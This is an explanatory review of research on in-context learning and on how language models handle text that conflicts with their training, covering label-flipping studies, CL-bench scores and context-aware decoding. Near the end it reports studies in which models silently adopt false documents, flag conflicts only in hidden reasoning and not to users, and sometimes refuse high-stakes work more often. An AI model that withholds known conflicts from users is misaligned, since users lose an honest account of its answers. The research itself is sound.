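In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave the models 16 examples from each dataset and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by no more than about five points and stayed well above the models' accuracy without examples. It fell further when the researchers replaced the label names with random English words or took the example texts from an unrelated source. They concluded that the examples mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and what format to use.

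*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested models on prompts whose examples had reversed or meaningless labels. When every label was reversed, small models still gave the true sentiment. The largest models followed the examples, so their accuracy against the true labels dropped far below 50%. Large models also did much better than small ones with meaningless labels. Further training to follow instructions made models less likely to follow reversed labels.

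These results seem to conflict, but one model could produce both. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) had proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about which of the tasks it knows from training is under way. Say it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and each example shifts the odds by a factor of r towards the reading it fits:

odds after the examples = 1,000 × r^(examples that fit the usual meaning − examples that fit the reversed one)

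With 16 random labels, about eight fit each reading, so they cancel out. The odds stay near 1,000 to 1, and the model labels new reviews correctly. With reversed labels, every example favours the reversed meaning. If r is 4, five examples bring the odds to about even, and 16 make it almost certain that the labels are reversed. If r is only 1.2, because the model is worse at relating labels to texts, the odds after 16 reversed examples are still 54 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning. That model would seem to be ignoring the labels. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small effect from random labels is weak evidence against learning.

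*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately. Recognition, tested with random labels, barely improved with larger models or more examples, while learning, tested with arbitrary symbols as labels, improved with both.

A model given reversed labels could recognise "give the opposite answer" as another task it already knows. To test models on a task they could not have seen in training, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) asked them to identify who had written each of a set of private messages between members of the research team. The models learned to do this from labelled examples. The study also found that random labels did affect the models' predictions, which became clear when the researchers examined probabilities as well as final answers, and that models had trouble fully overcoming a preference acquired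 in training.

### Reading a cipher

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) changes the input text but not the labels. It replaces some of the words in the examples and the test item with unrelated ones. In one version, the swaps follow a fixed code, in which each swapped word always has the same replacement and no two words share one. If "film" always became "carpet" and "dull" always became "seven", a reader with enough examples could work out that "seven" goes with bad reviews. In the control version, the swaps follow no reversible code.

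Both versions look equally garbled and leave the same amount of ordinary English from which to recognise the task. Only the reversible version contains a code to learn, so any advantage on it measures learning. The six models did better with the reversible code on all four datasets, but only slightly.

That is good evidence that a model learns something, but a poor measure of how much it can learn. Breaking a code from a few dozen short texts is hard for people too, and the test doesn't measure anything else the model learns.

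### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's context window could hold a few dozen short examples at most. A million-token window can hold thousands, and putting so many in a prompt is called many-shot prompting. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested it on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, the model had to label financial news as negative, neutral or positive after the researchers had rotated the labels so that each word stood for a different sentiment. The model did far worse than with normal labels when given a few examples, but nearly as well when given hundreds. The odds calculation predicts this, since enough consistent evidence overcomes any fixed starting preference.

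The model also improved at tasks where familiar words were little help, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of digits was odd or even. On this task, it was still improving at around 8,000 examples. On some other tasks, accuracy declined after a certain number of examples.

Many-shot prompting may involve less learning than it appears to. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave open models up to 2,000 examples of tasks with many possible labels, and accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew. They then restricted attention so that each example could attend only to a small group of neighbouring examples, while the test item could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. If the model had been combining all the examples into a better rule, the restriction should have lowered accuracy. More examples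 seem to help because one of them is then more likely to closely resemble the test item, and the model can imitate that example.

Larger sets of examples also make models less sensitive to the order of the examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found that, of the 24 possible orders of four examples, some gave GPT-3-era models close to their best accuracy while others left them near guessing. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling mattered much less in long prompts, although putting all the examples of one label together still lowered accuracy. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, so how far this applies to the frontier models of 2026 is a guess.

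### Going beyond the examples

Imitating a similar example doesn't work when the new case differs from all the examples. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting facts about made-up things in a Gemini model's prompt with training the model further on the same facts. A statement that glims are heavier than torps, for example, implies that torps are lighter than glims. The model generally drew such inferences much better when the facts were in its prompt.

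De Wynter (2025) is more pessimistic in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, which tests models on formal puzzles such as checking strings and finding routes through mazes. More examples raised accuracy, but the models relied on regularities in the prompt and did worse when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples. Their scores also differed greatly between puzzles with much the same formal structure, which would not happen if they had learned the underlying procedure.

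The two findings are compatible because a model can reason directly from a stated fact, but has to infer from examples which of many possible rules produced them.

*Continual Learning Bench*, a newer test, measures whether systems improve with experience. Its successive tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game, which a system that remembers earlier tasks can discover. (It is also abbreviated to CL-Bench but is unrelated to the benchmark described next.) Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the test ranks the simplest approach, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary in-context learning, first of 12 systems, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned 0.185 and cost about a quarter more. The difference in reward could easily be chance, but the agent's extra machinery brought no visible benefit.

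### New rules, procedures and data

Labelling reviews requires a model to learn at most one rule, whereas the contract's compensation scheme has many rules that depend on one another and comes with no worked examples. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to learn such material from the prompt context learning. The team, from Tencent and Fudan University, released the benchmark in February 2026 with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts in each field wrote the contexts, the tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no checks for grading the answers, spending about 20 hours on each context. About half the tasks follow on from earlier ones in the same conversation.

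| Category | What the model has to learn | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A fictional country's law, a new financial instrument | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new game, an invented programming language | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual, a workflow | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Laws behind experimental data, a simulated environment | 16,700 | 18.1% |

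A model that had seen the material in training could answer without learning anything. The experts therefore invented some material, altered real material (by changing a historical event or a scientific definition, for example), and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. As a check, Dou and colleagues asked the questions without the contexts, and the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

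When given the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. All ten models reasoned before answering, and raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by only 2.5 points.

Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last category to the difficulty of working out a law from data rather than applying one stated in the text. The subcategory results don't support this explanation very well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, above its overall average. Observational data (16.8%) and simulations lowered the category's average. Among the rule systems, GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks on laws and regulations, while most models solved under 15% of those on new mathematical systems. How a model must use the rules seems to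 matter at least as much as whether it must discover them.

These inputs are short by current standards, averaging 10,400 tokens, or about one percent of a frontier model's window. A model could therefore fail nearly all of these tasks without encountering the problems of very long inputs. Scores fell as inputs grew, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and longest groups. This drop is hard to interpret because the paper labels the longest group as 120,000 tokens and over but lists the longest input as 65,000 tokens. Longer inputs probably also contain more complicated rules, which could explain part of the drop.

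### One missed check fails the task

GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% on *CL-bench* is the share of tasks on which it passed every check, so it may have gotten much more than a quarter of the material right. Tasks have 16.6 checks on average, and Tencent Hunyuan's code for the benchmark assigns a 1 to an answer that passes all of them and a 0 to any other answer. If a model passed each check independently with probability p, it would solve a task with n checks with probability p^n. With 17 checks per task, a model that passes 95% of checks would solve only 42% of tasks, and it would need to pass 99.4% of checks to solve 90% of tasks.

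*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort passed 76.0% of the checks and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of passing each check, it would solve about 1% of tasks of average size, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single check, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

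Whether strict scoring is fair depends on the task. A compensation claim with the right tiers but the wrong cap is wrong, and the customer gets no benefit from the fifteen correct steps. A summary with one missing detail, however, may still be useful.

Strict scoring also magnifies grading errors. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of the 100 judgements they checked. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of correct items would fail about 16% of perfect answers to tasks with 17 checks. No model should therefore be expected to score 100%, but at that error rate the limit would still be far above 25%.

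### Requirements nobody asked about

To find what the failed checks had in common, Zhong and colleagues sorted all the checks into those about content (what the answer states) and those about local specifications (the form, steps or validation that the context requires). In one example, the model is asked to log anomalies in a stream of events. The 40,000 tokens of documentation contain a rule that a log must include the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a reserved event number is skipped. A model can find the missing number and still fail because it leaves out the flag.

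Specifications made up 55.4% of the checks and content 22.6%, with the rest unclear. When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single check, that check concerned a specification three-quarters of the time. The user's question contained hints of fewer than a quarter of these requirements, but 95.5% of them had a basis in the context. Only 70 did not, too few to explain low scores on 1,899 tasks.

This makes it less surprising that better searching doesn't help much. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve published methods for retrieving, reorganising or double-checking material, and none beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than a point. However, many of the methods' scores seem to come from a sample of 300 tasks rather than the full set. The standard error for a sample that small is over two points, which could hide a modest gain but not a large one.

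Their own method has the model first write a private list of everything the context requires of an answer. The model then drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and repairs it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. A list from a different task lowered the model's score below the starting point, and the same amount of general self-criticism brought no gain, so the improvement must come from the particular requirements on the list.

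The gain is smaller than the diagnosis would suggest. The lists covered 94.4% of the specification checks and were in the model's context as it wrote, yet it still failed 72% of tasks. The model evidently has trouble meeting all the requirements at once, in addition to missing some of them.

### Ignoring the context and misusing it

Suppose the contract limits compensation for outages to 15% of the monthly fee. A model might ignore this passage and apply no limit, or it might misuse the passage by applying the 15% to each outage separately or to the annual fee. Highlighting or moving the passage may fix the first error, but the second occurs after the model has already found the passage.

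In Dou and colleagues' table of errors, seven of the ten models, including all of the best ones, misused the context more often than they ignored it, although the paper's introduction attributes the larger share of failures to ignored context. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55.3% of its failures and misused it in 61.5%, since one answer can do both. The three models that ignored context more often than they misused it were among the four weakest. Better models seem to overlook less, but they don't seem much better at applying what they notice.

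Graders can judge whether a model used its context only from its answer. In one task, the context documented a drone delivery system, and the user demanded a function called "force_launch_override()" to skip the safety checks. No such function existed. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused and offered a safe alternative, but left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. The omission looks like ignored context, but the model's explanation mentioned the error code connected with that request, so it had evidently processed at least part of the relevant passage.

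### Chats, notes and bank statements

Two months later, the same organisations released *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses 405 everyday contexts such as group chats, scattered notes, game logs and fitness records. Unlike professional documents, these contexts usually don't state their rules. Each comes with one task and an average of 13 checks, again with no credit for a partly correct answer. GPT-5.4, the best of ten models, solved 19.3% of the tasks, compared with 1.7% without the contexts. The average across the ten models was 13.8%.

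Misused context was more common here than ignored context, occurring in 76% to 84% of each model's failures compared with 35% to 45%. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find a person's largest recurring expense from four months of bank statements. It correctly identified convenience stores but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals. In group chats, models most often confused people's roles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the woman who had set up a chat channel and written its rules for the senior member of a team, although a colleague made all the final decisions.

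Fitness and health records were the hardest material, with a best score of 10.4%. In a typical task, the model receives workout logs from before and after an injury and must determine which muscles were affected and whether the person has recovered. This requires identifying a trend across dozens of log entries.

Near misses were again common. GPT-5.4's score rose from 19% to about 77% when it had to pass only 60% of a task's checks to solve it. Its success was also inconsistent, and on a sample of 50 tasks, the share it solved on every attempt fell sharply as the number of attempts rose from one to four.

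The contexts range from 5,400 to 170,800 tokens, but length alone did not explain how hard the tasks were. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest group, solving 23.1% of tasks with contexts over 32,000 tokens. Without reasoning, several models got worse as the input grew. The result with reasoning doesn't prove that length is harmless, because the groups contain different kinds of task. Chats and notes never exceed 35,000 tokens, so nearly all the longest contexts are logs and activity records. These include game logs, which were among the easiest types for GPT-5.4. It solved 30.4% of the game-log tasks. A fair test of length would add unrelated messages to the same chat and repeat the question.

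### Scores since the spring

The most recent scores are from a comparison Tencent published in July 2026 when it released its Hy3 model. According to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the release, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% on CL-bench and Hy3 23.8%. Hy3 scored 17.0% on CL-bench Life, below GPT-5.4's result from April.

| Benchmark | Best score at release | July 2026 |
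|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1, 23.7% (February) | Claude Opus 4.8, 24.8% |
| CL-bench Life | GPT-5.4, 19.3% (April) | Hy3, 17.0% |

A 1.1-point rise on CL-bench in five months is within ordinary variation between runs. Both benchmarks come from Tencent, which has an interest in how its own model compares. Nobody appears to have published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so these scores are for models at least one generation behind the best of late 2026.

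Hy3's results are some evidence that better retrieval will not raise these scores much by itself. Between its preview version in April and the full release in July, its score on MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out one of several near-identical passages, rose from 42.9% to 75.1%, while its score on CL-bench Life rose only from 15.7% to 17.0%. 字母榜 reports that Tencent improved the training data and expanded reinforcement learning during those three months without changing the model's architecture.

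## When the supplied text conflicts with what the model already knows

A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. The model can make the mistake of keeping a wrong answer despite correct text. For example, if an amendment to a services contract sets a notice period of ninety days, the model may still answer "thirty", the period used in many other contracts. It can also give up a correct answer for false text. A model that would otherwise give the right maximum dose of a drug may repeat the wrong one after a user pastes in a web page that contains it. Making a model trust its context more tends to reduce the first error and increase the second.

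### Counting the two errors

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured both errors with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Experts had already established the right answers from scientific evidence. The team formed 920 pairs of real web pages, with one page in each pair supporting the right answer and the other supporting the wrong one. They put each question to models with no page, with the correct page and with the incorrect page, then calculated two conditional probabilities:

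- keeping a wrong answer: P(wrong with the correct page | wrong with no page)
- giving up a right answer: P(wrong with the incorrect page | right with no page)

Meditron3-8B, a small open model adapted for medicine, was right in 758 of the 920 cases (82.4%) with no page. With the correct page, it was still wrong in about 62 of the 162 cases it had originally missed (38.3%). With the incorrect page, it became wrong in about 242 of the 758 it had originally got right (31.9%), though another figure in the paper implies about 216. Llama 3.1 8B, the general model on which Meditron is based, did much worse, with corresponding rates of 66.5% and 58.7%.

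Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying on parametric knowledge than by following a misleading page. The error rates support this, but in absolute numbers Meditron made about four times as many errors by following a misleading page, because it had far more right answers that such a page could change. The rate for relying on parametric knowledge is also based on 162 cases that may come from only about 14 questions, since a model gives one answer per question when it has no page, and each question appears in about 11 pairs on average.

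Llama probably misread some of the pages, which average 2,347 words, rather than simply keeping its own answers. Its accuracy fell from 77.9% with no page to 70.0% with the correct page, whereas keeping its own answers would have left it at 77.9%. The rate at which models repeated a false page is hard to interpret because the prompt told them to answer from the given text, so a model that repeated a false page was following instructions. Even GPT-4o, which did best with the pages, fell from 77.5% accuracy with no page to 64.5% with the incorrect one, though it reached 97.5% with the correct one.

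### Swapped names and fluent passages

Early studies disagreed about which error was typical. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues trained models to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". Models returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on questions typed into Google, and up to 75% after training on questions about news articles.

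Larger models more often answered from memory instead of from the passage. So did models whose training passages often lacked the answer, presumably because they had learned not to rely on the passage. Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data and tested the model on new questions with familiar answers. Among responses that gave either the original or the replacement answer, the share giving the original fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. How much a model relies on the context therefore seems to depend partly on its training. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that a model trained to read many passages at once relied little on memory, giving memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

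Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models that had no special training for the task, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first recorded each model's own answer and explanation, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. In one passage, the town of Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a seat of government. When the prompt contained only such false passages, ChatGPT followed them about 96% of the time, GPT-4 91% and Google's PaLM 2 84%.

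The same models mostly kept their original answers when Xie and colleagues swapped only a name. One altered sentence said that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. The rest of such a sentence still points to the original answer, which is good evidence against the new name. Both tests used the same models, so comparing them gives better evidence than a comparison with the 2021 study, which used different models and a different kind of training.

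The fluent passages were much less persuasive when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the model's own answer. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 chose its own answer 65% of the time, and about 80% for the most popular subjects. Adding passages for one answer made models more likely to choose it, much as adding examples with reversed labels can change how a model labels film reviews. ChatGPT adopted the false answer 56.7% of the time when a full passage supported it, but only 18.8% when the prompt gave the answer alone. Shortening the passage for ChatGPT's own answer in the same way made almost no difference.

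### How far a false value is from the truth

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied the size of the error in the supplied text. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a document containing the answer. They changed the answers in the documents by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years, and replacing names with slightly or absurdly different ones. Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth.

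For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. The reference document gives 30 mg, and GPT-4o accepted that figure when shown it. It also accepted 45 mg from a false document, but rejected 300 mg and returned to 20 mg. Similarly, it accepted a change of birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, but not to "Simpsonsopolis". Models are therefore most likely to be misled by plausible errors, which people also tend to miss.

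Wu and colleagues measured the same two errors as the health study, but counted answers that matched neither source separately:

| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These models, from 2024 or earlier, rarely kept a wrong answer when the document contradicted it. They also adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability, which is sensible if that probability reflects how likely they are to be right.

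Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes an experiment by Marjanovic and colleagues in which supplied text changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time or depend on a point of view. This is a drawback for retrieval systems, because the documents they supply are most useful for facts that have changed since training.

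### Text that does not contain the answer

Even a passage that doesn't contradict a model's remembered answer can displace it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not use their stored knowledge in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even unrelated text. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they took questions that models had answered from memory and added one irrelevant passage that a search system had ranked highly. ChatGPT then gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time.

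Whether ChatGPT was wrong to answer "uncertain" depends on the task. Xie and colleagues expected models to abstain when the evidence supported no answer, so by their standard ChatGPT mostly did well. But "uncertain" doesn't help someone who wants the capital of France and has accidentally attached the wrong file. Llama 2 did badly by either standard, because a distractor led it to an irrelevant answer.

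*Sufficient Context* (2024) separates cases in which the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question from cases in which they don't, and sorts responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. This helps distinguish wrong answers that occur because the model misused good documents from those that occur because the search never found the necessary document and the model answered anyway. Models often gave a wrong answer when the documents were insufficient and they should have abstained.

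Suppose a user asks about a notice period that the contract sets at ninety days, but a search of the contract returns only the notice periods for audits and price changes. A model might answer with one of those, or with "thirty days" from its general knowledge of contracts. Either answer would look as if it came from the contract. A better prompt for reading the passages can't recover the missing ninety days, but an instruction to abstain when the passages don't settle the question could prevent a false answer.

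### Real documents behave differently

Most of these experiments used text that researchers or models had written to create a conflict. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2024) tested models on documents found by searching for evidence on real claims that needed fact-checking. People labelled whether each document supported or opposed the claim. Unlike most invented passages, many of these documents were incomplete, unreliable or hard to understand.

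The artificial datasets contained far more direct conflicts than the real documents did, and gave inflated scores for how much models used the text. They also exaggerated models' tendency to move away from the answer the text supports. With real documents, no single property predicted well whether a model would use the text. But models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, which tends to be direct and assertive, and of documents that closely resembled the claim. They made less use of long documents.

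A figure such as 96% is a poor forecast for a working retrieval system because it comes from prompts in which every passage was fluent, stayed on topic and stated the same false answer without hedging. A real search may return one page with the right answer, two that are vague and one that is out of date. The artificial experiments are still useful for showing causes, since they are the only way to change one feature of a text and keep the rest the same.

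### Three regimes

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata proposed that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested three different situations, or regimes:

1. The model receives one document and nothing brings its own answer into play. The quality of the document matters most.
2. The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both present. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
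3. The task specifies whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge. This instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each accompanied by a sentence giving a false answer. In a second setup, the model answered the question first and then received the false sentence in a new message. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

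| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

In the second regime, most models adopted the false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 adopted it for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the figure for popular subjects.) Gemini showed almost no such difference, although it could disregard the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge.

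The regimes explain part of the disagreement. The tests with swapped names and with fluent passages both belong to the first regime, and the quality of the text seems to account for their different results. But the evidence for this comes from the older experiments, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary text quality. The new results also suggest that a false text doesn't need to be elaborate. One bare sentence was enough for nearly every model, perhaps because it contained nothing that pointed to the original answer.

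*ClashEval* fits the framework less well. It also gave models a single document, yet their confidence in their own answers affected whether they followed it, an influence the framework assigns to the second regime. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception in the new experiment too. When the false sentence appeared alone, the model adopted it for 94.7% of obscure subjects but only 72.0% of popular ones. The quality of the text and the strength of the model's knowledge probably both matter in every regime, in different proportions.

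The second regime also changed two things at once, because the model had already answered and the message with the false sentence began by saying that a new source disagreed. That opening alerts the model to the conflict, so it could account for some of Claude's fall from 99% to 85%. Repeating the test without the opening would show how much of the fall depends on the model having answered first.

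The third regime had the largest effect, but its instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. Asking for the model's own knowledge without that warning may protect accuracy less. In *Task Matters*, Jeripity Venkata, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible conflicting text. Their texts, models and instructions all differed from those in the newer test, so the reason for the gap between the two tests' results is uncertain.

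### Conflicts that never reach the user

A model can notice a conflict and not mention it. Luo, Rath and colleagues looked for this behavior in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (November 2026). They selected exam questions in health, psychology and economics that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had another model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. They also used two older sets of conflicting texts.

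Models followed the false document more than half the time on every set of multiple-choice questions except one, whose claims were openly absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini was closer to the two open models. Only about a third of all responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, and GPT-5.4's responses did so most often.

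Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the false document without flagging any conflict. More than half of responses followed the document and only a third flagged a conflict, so at least about one in six must have followed it without a flag. The true share is probably much higher, because most of the responses that flagged a conflict kept the right answer.

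Gemini and the two open models flagged the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat applications hide the reasoning by default, so the user would not see those flags. Claude flagged conflicts far more often in its explanation than in its reasoning. Some models, especially Gemini and Qwen, also flagged the conflict to the user but still chose the document's answer.

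The researchers then gave the models more realistic work. One false document concerned a man with a stab wound and signs of fluid pressing on his heart. The right treatment is to drain that fluid, but the document recommended draining the space around the lungs. The user wanted help with personal study notes in the low-stakes version and with updating an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes version. Claude refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the error more often than any other model. The remaining three models complied about equally often at both levels of stakes.

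Models nearly always flagged the conflict in the least plausible documents, but did so only about a quarter of the time in the most plausible ones. This result is partly circular, because the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, and a model that misses an error will tend to rate the document as plausible. Ratings by experts in each field would give a fairer test.

These were single requests with no standing instructions, so a company that told its model to report conflicts might get better results. The models also occasionally flagged a conflict in accurate documents. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, but they are recent enough to suggest that silent adoption continued after the models of 2023.

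### Copying from the context and recalling from the weights

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's representation separately. The feed-forward network has no direct access to other tokens, so its output depends on its weights and the information attention has already brought in. This suggests a simple account of knowledge conflict, in which some attention heads copy "ninety" from the amendment, feed-forward layers supply "thirty" from training, and the model outputs the answer with the stronger total support.

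ReDeEP, a 2025 method for detecting unsupported answers, builds on this account. It compares how much the model uses the document with how much the feed-forward layers change the predicted words. According to Jeripity Venkata, interventions traced errors to attention heads that did not retain what they had copied and to feed-forward layers that added too much stored knowledge.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disrupted Qwen3-8B's use of context by altering a small part of each token's representation that has almost no direct effect on which word comes next. In four middle layers, they shuffled this part, about 5% of the dimensions, between tokens and left the rest in place. On passages with swapped names, the model then favoured the document's answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. On fluent false passages, it did so in 54%, down from 98%. Its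 recall of facts with no document hardly changed.

Shuffling a different part of the representation, chosen to do the same general damage to the model's predictions, had nearly the opposite effect, barely changing the use of documents but lowering recall by 14 to 17 points. A model therefore seems to use at least partly separate mechanisms for using documents and for recall. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where document use fell from 83% to 65% and from 96% to 92%.

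In the same experiment, weakening the document made the remembered answer and an arbitrary wrong answer of the same type more likely by almost the same amount. If the document and the stored fact were simply competing, the remembered answer should have gained most. The model fell back on whatever was generally plausible, as an earlier model did when it answered "the Golden Gate Bridge" after researchers had disabled its retrieval heads.

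Stored facts are not confined to the feed-forward layers. Augenstein reports that most of the neurons examined in those layers could be removed without much change to a model's predictions. Jin and colleagues, cited by Jeripity Venkata, found that some attention heads mainly carry remembered facts and others mainly carry information from the context. All the intervention evidence here comes from small open models, since outsiders cannot alter the internals of closed ones.

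### Tipping the balance towards the text

A developer can favour the document without retraining the model. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, the model scores each possible next token twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. The method combines them like this:

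final score = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

This equals the logit with the document plus a times the change that the document caused. A larger a therefore gives the document more influence. Take a = 1 and suppose the model is choosing between the contract's "ninety" and the "thirty" it remembers from other contracts:

| Answer | Logit with the document | Logit without it | Change | Final score |
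|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety (document) | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Thirty (memory) | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The document made "ninety" much more likely, but still slightly less likely than "thirty". If these are the only two options, the adjustment raises the probability of "ninety" from 38% to 88%. Any value of a above 0.2 would change the answer to "ninety".

Shi and colleagues used context-aware decoding, which compares a model's predictions with and without the document and favors words that the document makes more likely. It made summaries from four families of models more faithful, and LLaMA's scores on measures of factual accuracy rose by 14.3%. The method worked especially well when the document contradicted what the model knew. It needs about twice as much computation, because the model has to run both with and without the document, and it requires access to the logits.

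The formula measures how much the document changed the scores, not whether the change was an improvement. If the ninety days came from a forged amendment, the numbers in the table would be the same, and the method would turn a right answer into a wrong one. It would also increase the influence of fluent false passages, which models already follow too readily.

Context-aware decoding can introduce an error even when the document would not otherwise mislead the model. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 3.0 with or without the document, but the document mentions another name and raises its logit from 0 to 1.8. The model would normally answer correctly. With a = 1, the right answer still scores 3.0, but the other name scores 3.6, so the model chooses it instead. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a variant intended to prevent such errors. Augenstein describes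 a comparison of many ways to influence how models use context, from prompts to changes inside the model, in which no method was clearly best.

### When the text should win

When a question is about a supplied contract, the model should follow the text over what it already knows, because the contract defines the correct answer. The same applies to a company's current prices, the rules of an invented game or a request to summarise an article. A model that changes the events of a novel to match real history has failed at its task. But a faithful summary of a false article may still need a note about the error.

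Questions about the world are different, because the document is only evidence. Suppose a document is right with probability p and the model's own answer with probability m, independently of each other. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the chance that it is the document is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + m(1 − p)]

Suppose a document is right 95% of the time and conflicts with the model on an obscure fact. If the model gets such facts right 60% of the time, the document is right in 93% of these conflicts. If the model is right 99% of the time, the figure falls to 16%. The model should follow the text whenever the text is more likely to be right than its own memory. It is therefore reasonable for a model to hold on to famous facts more firmly than obscure ones, but adopting any unsupported sentence 98% of the time makes sense only if the source is very reliable.

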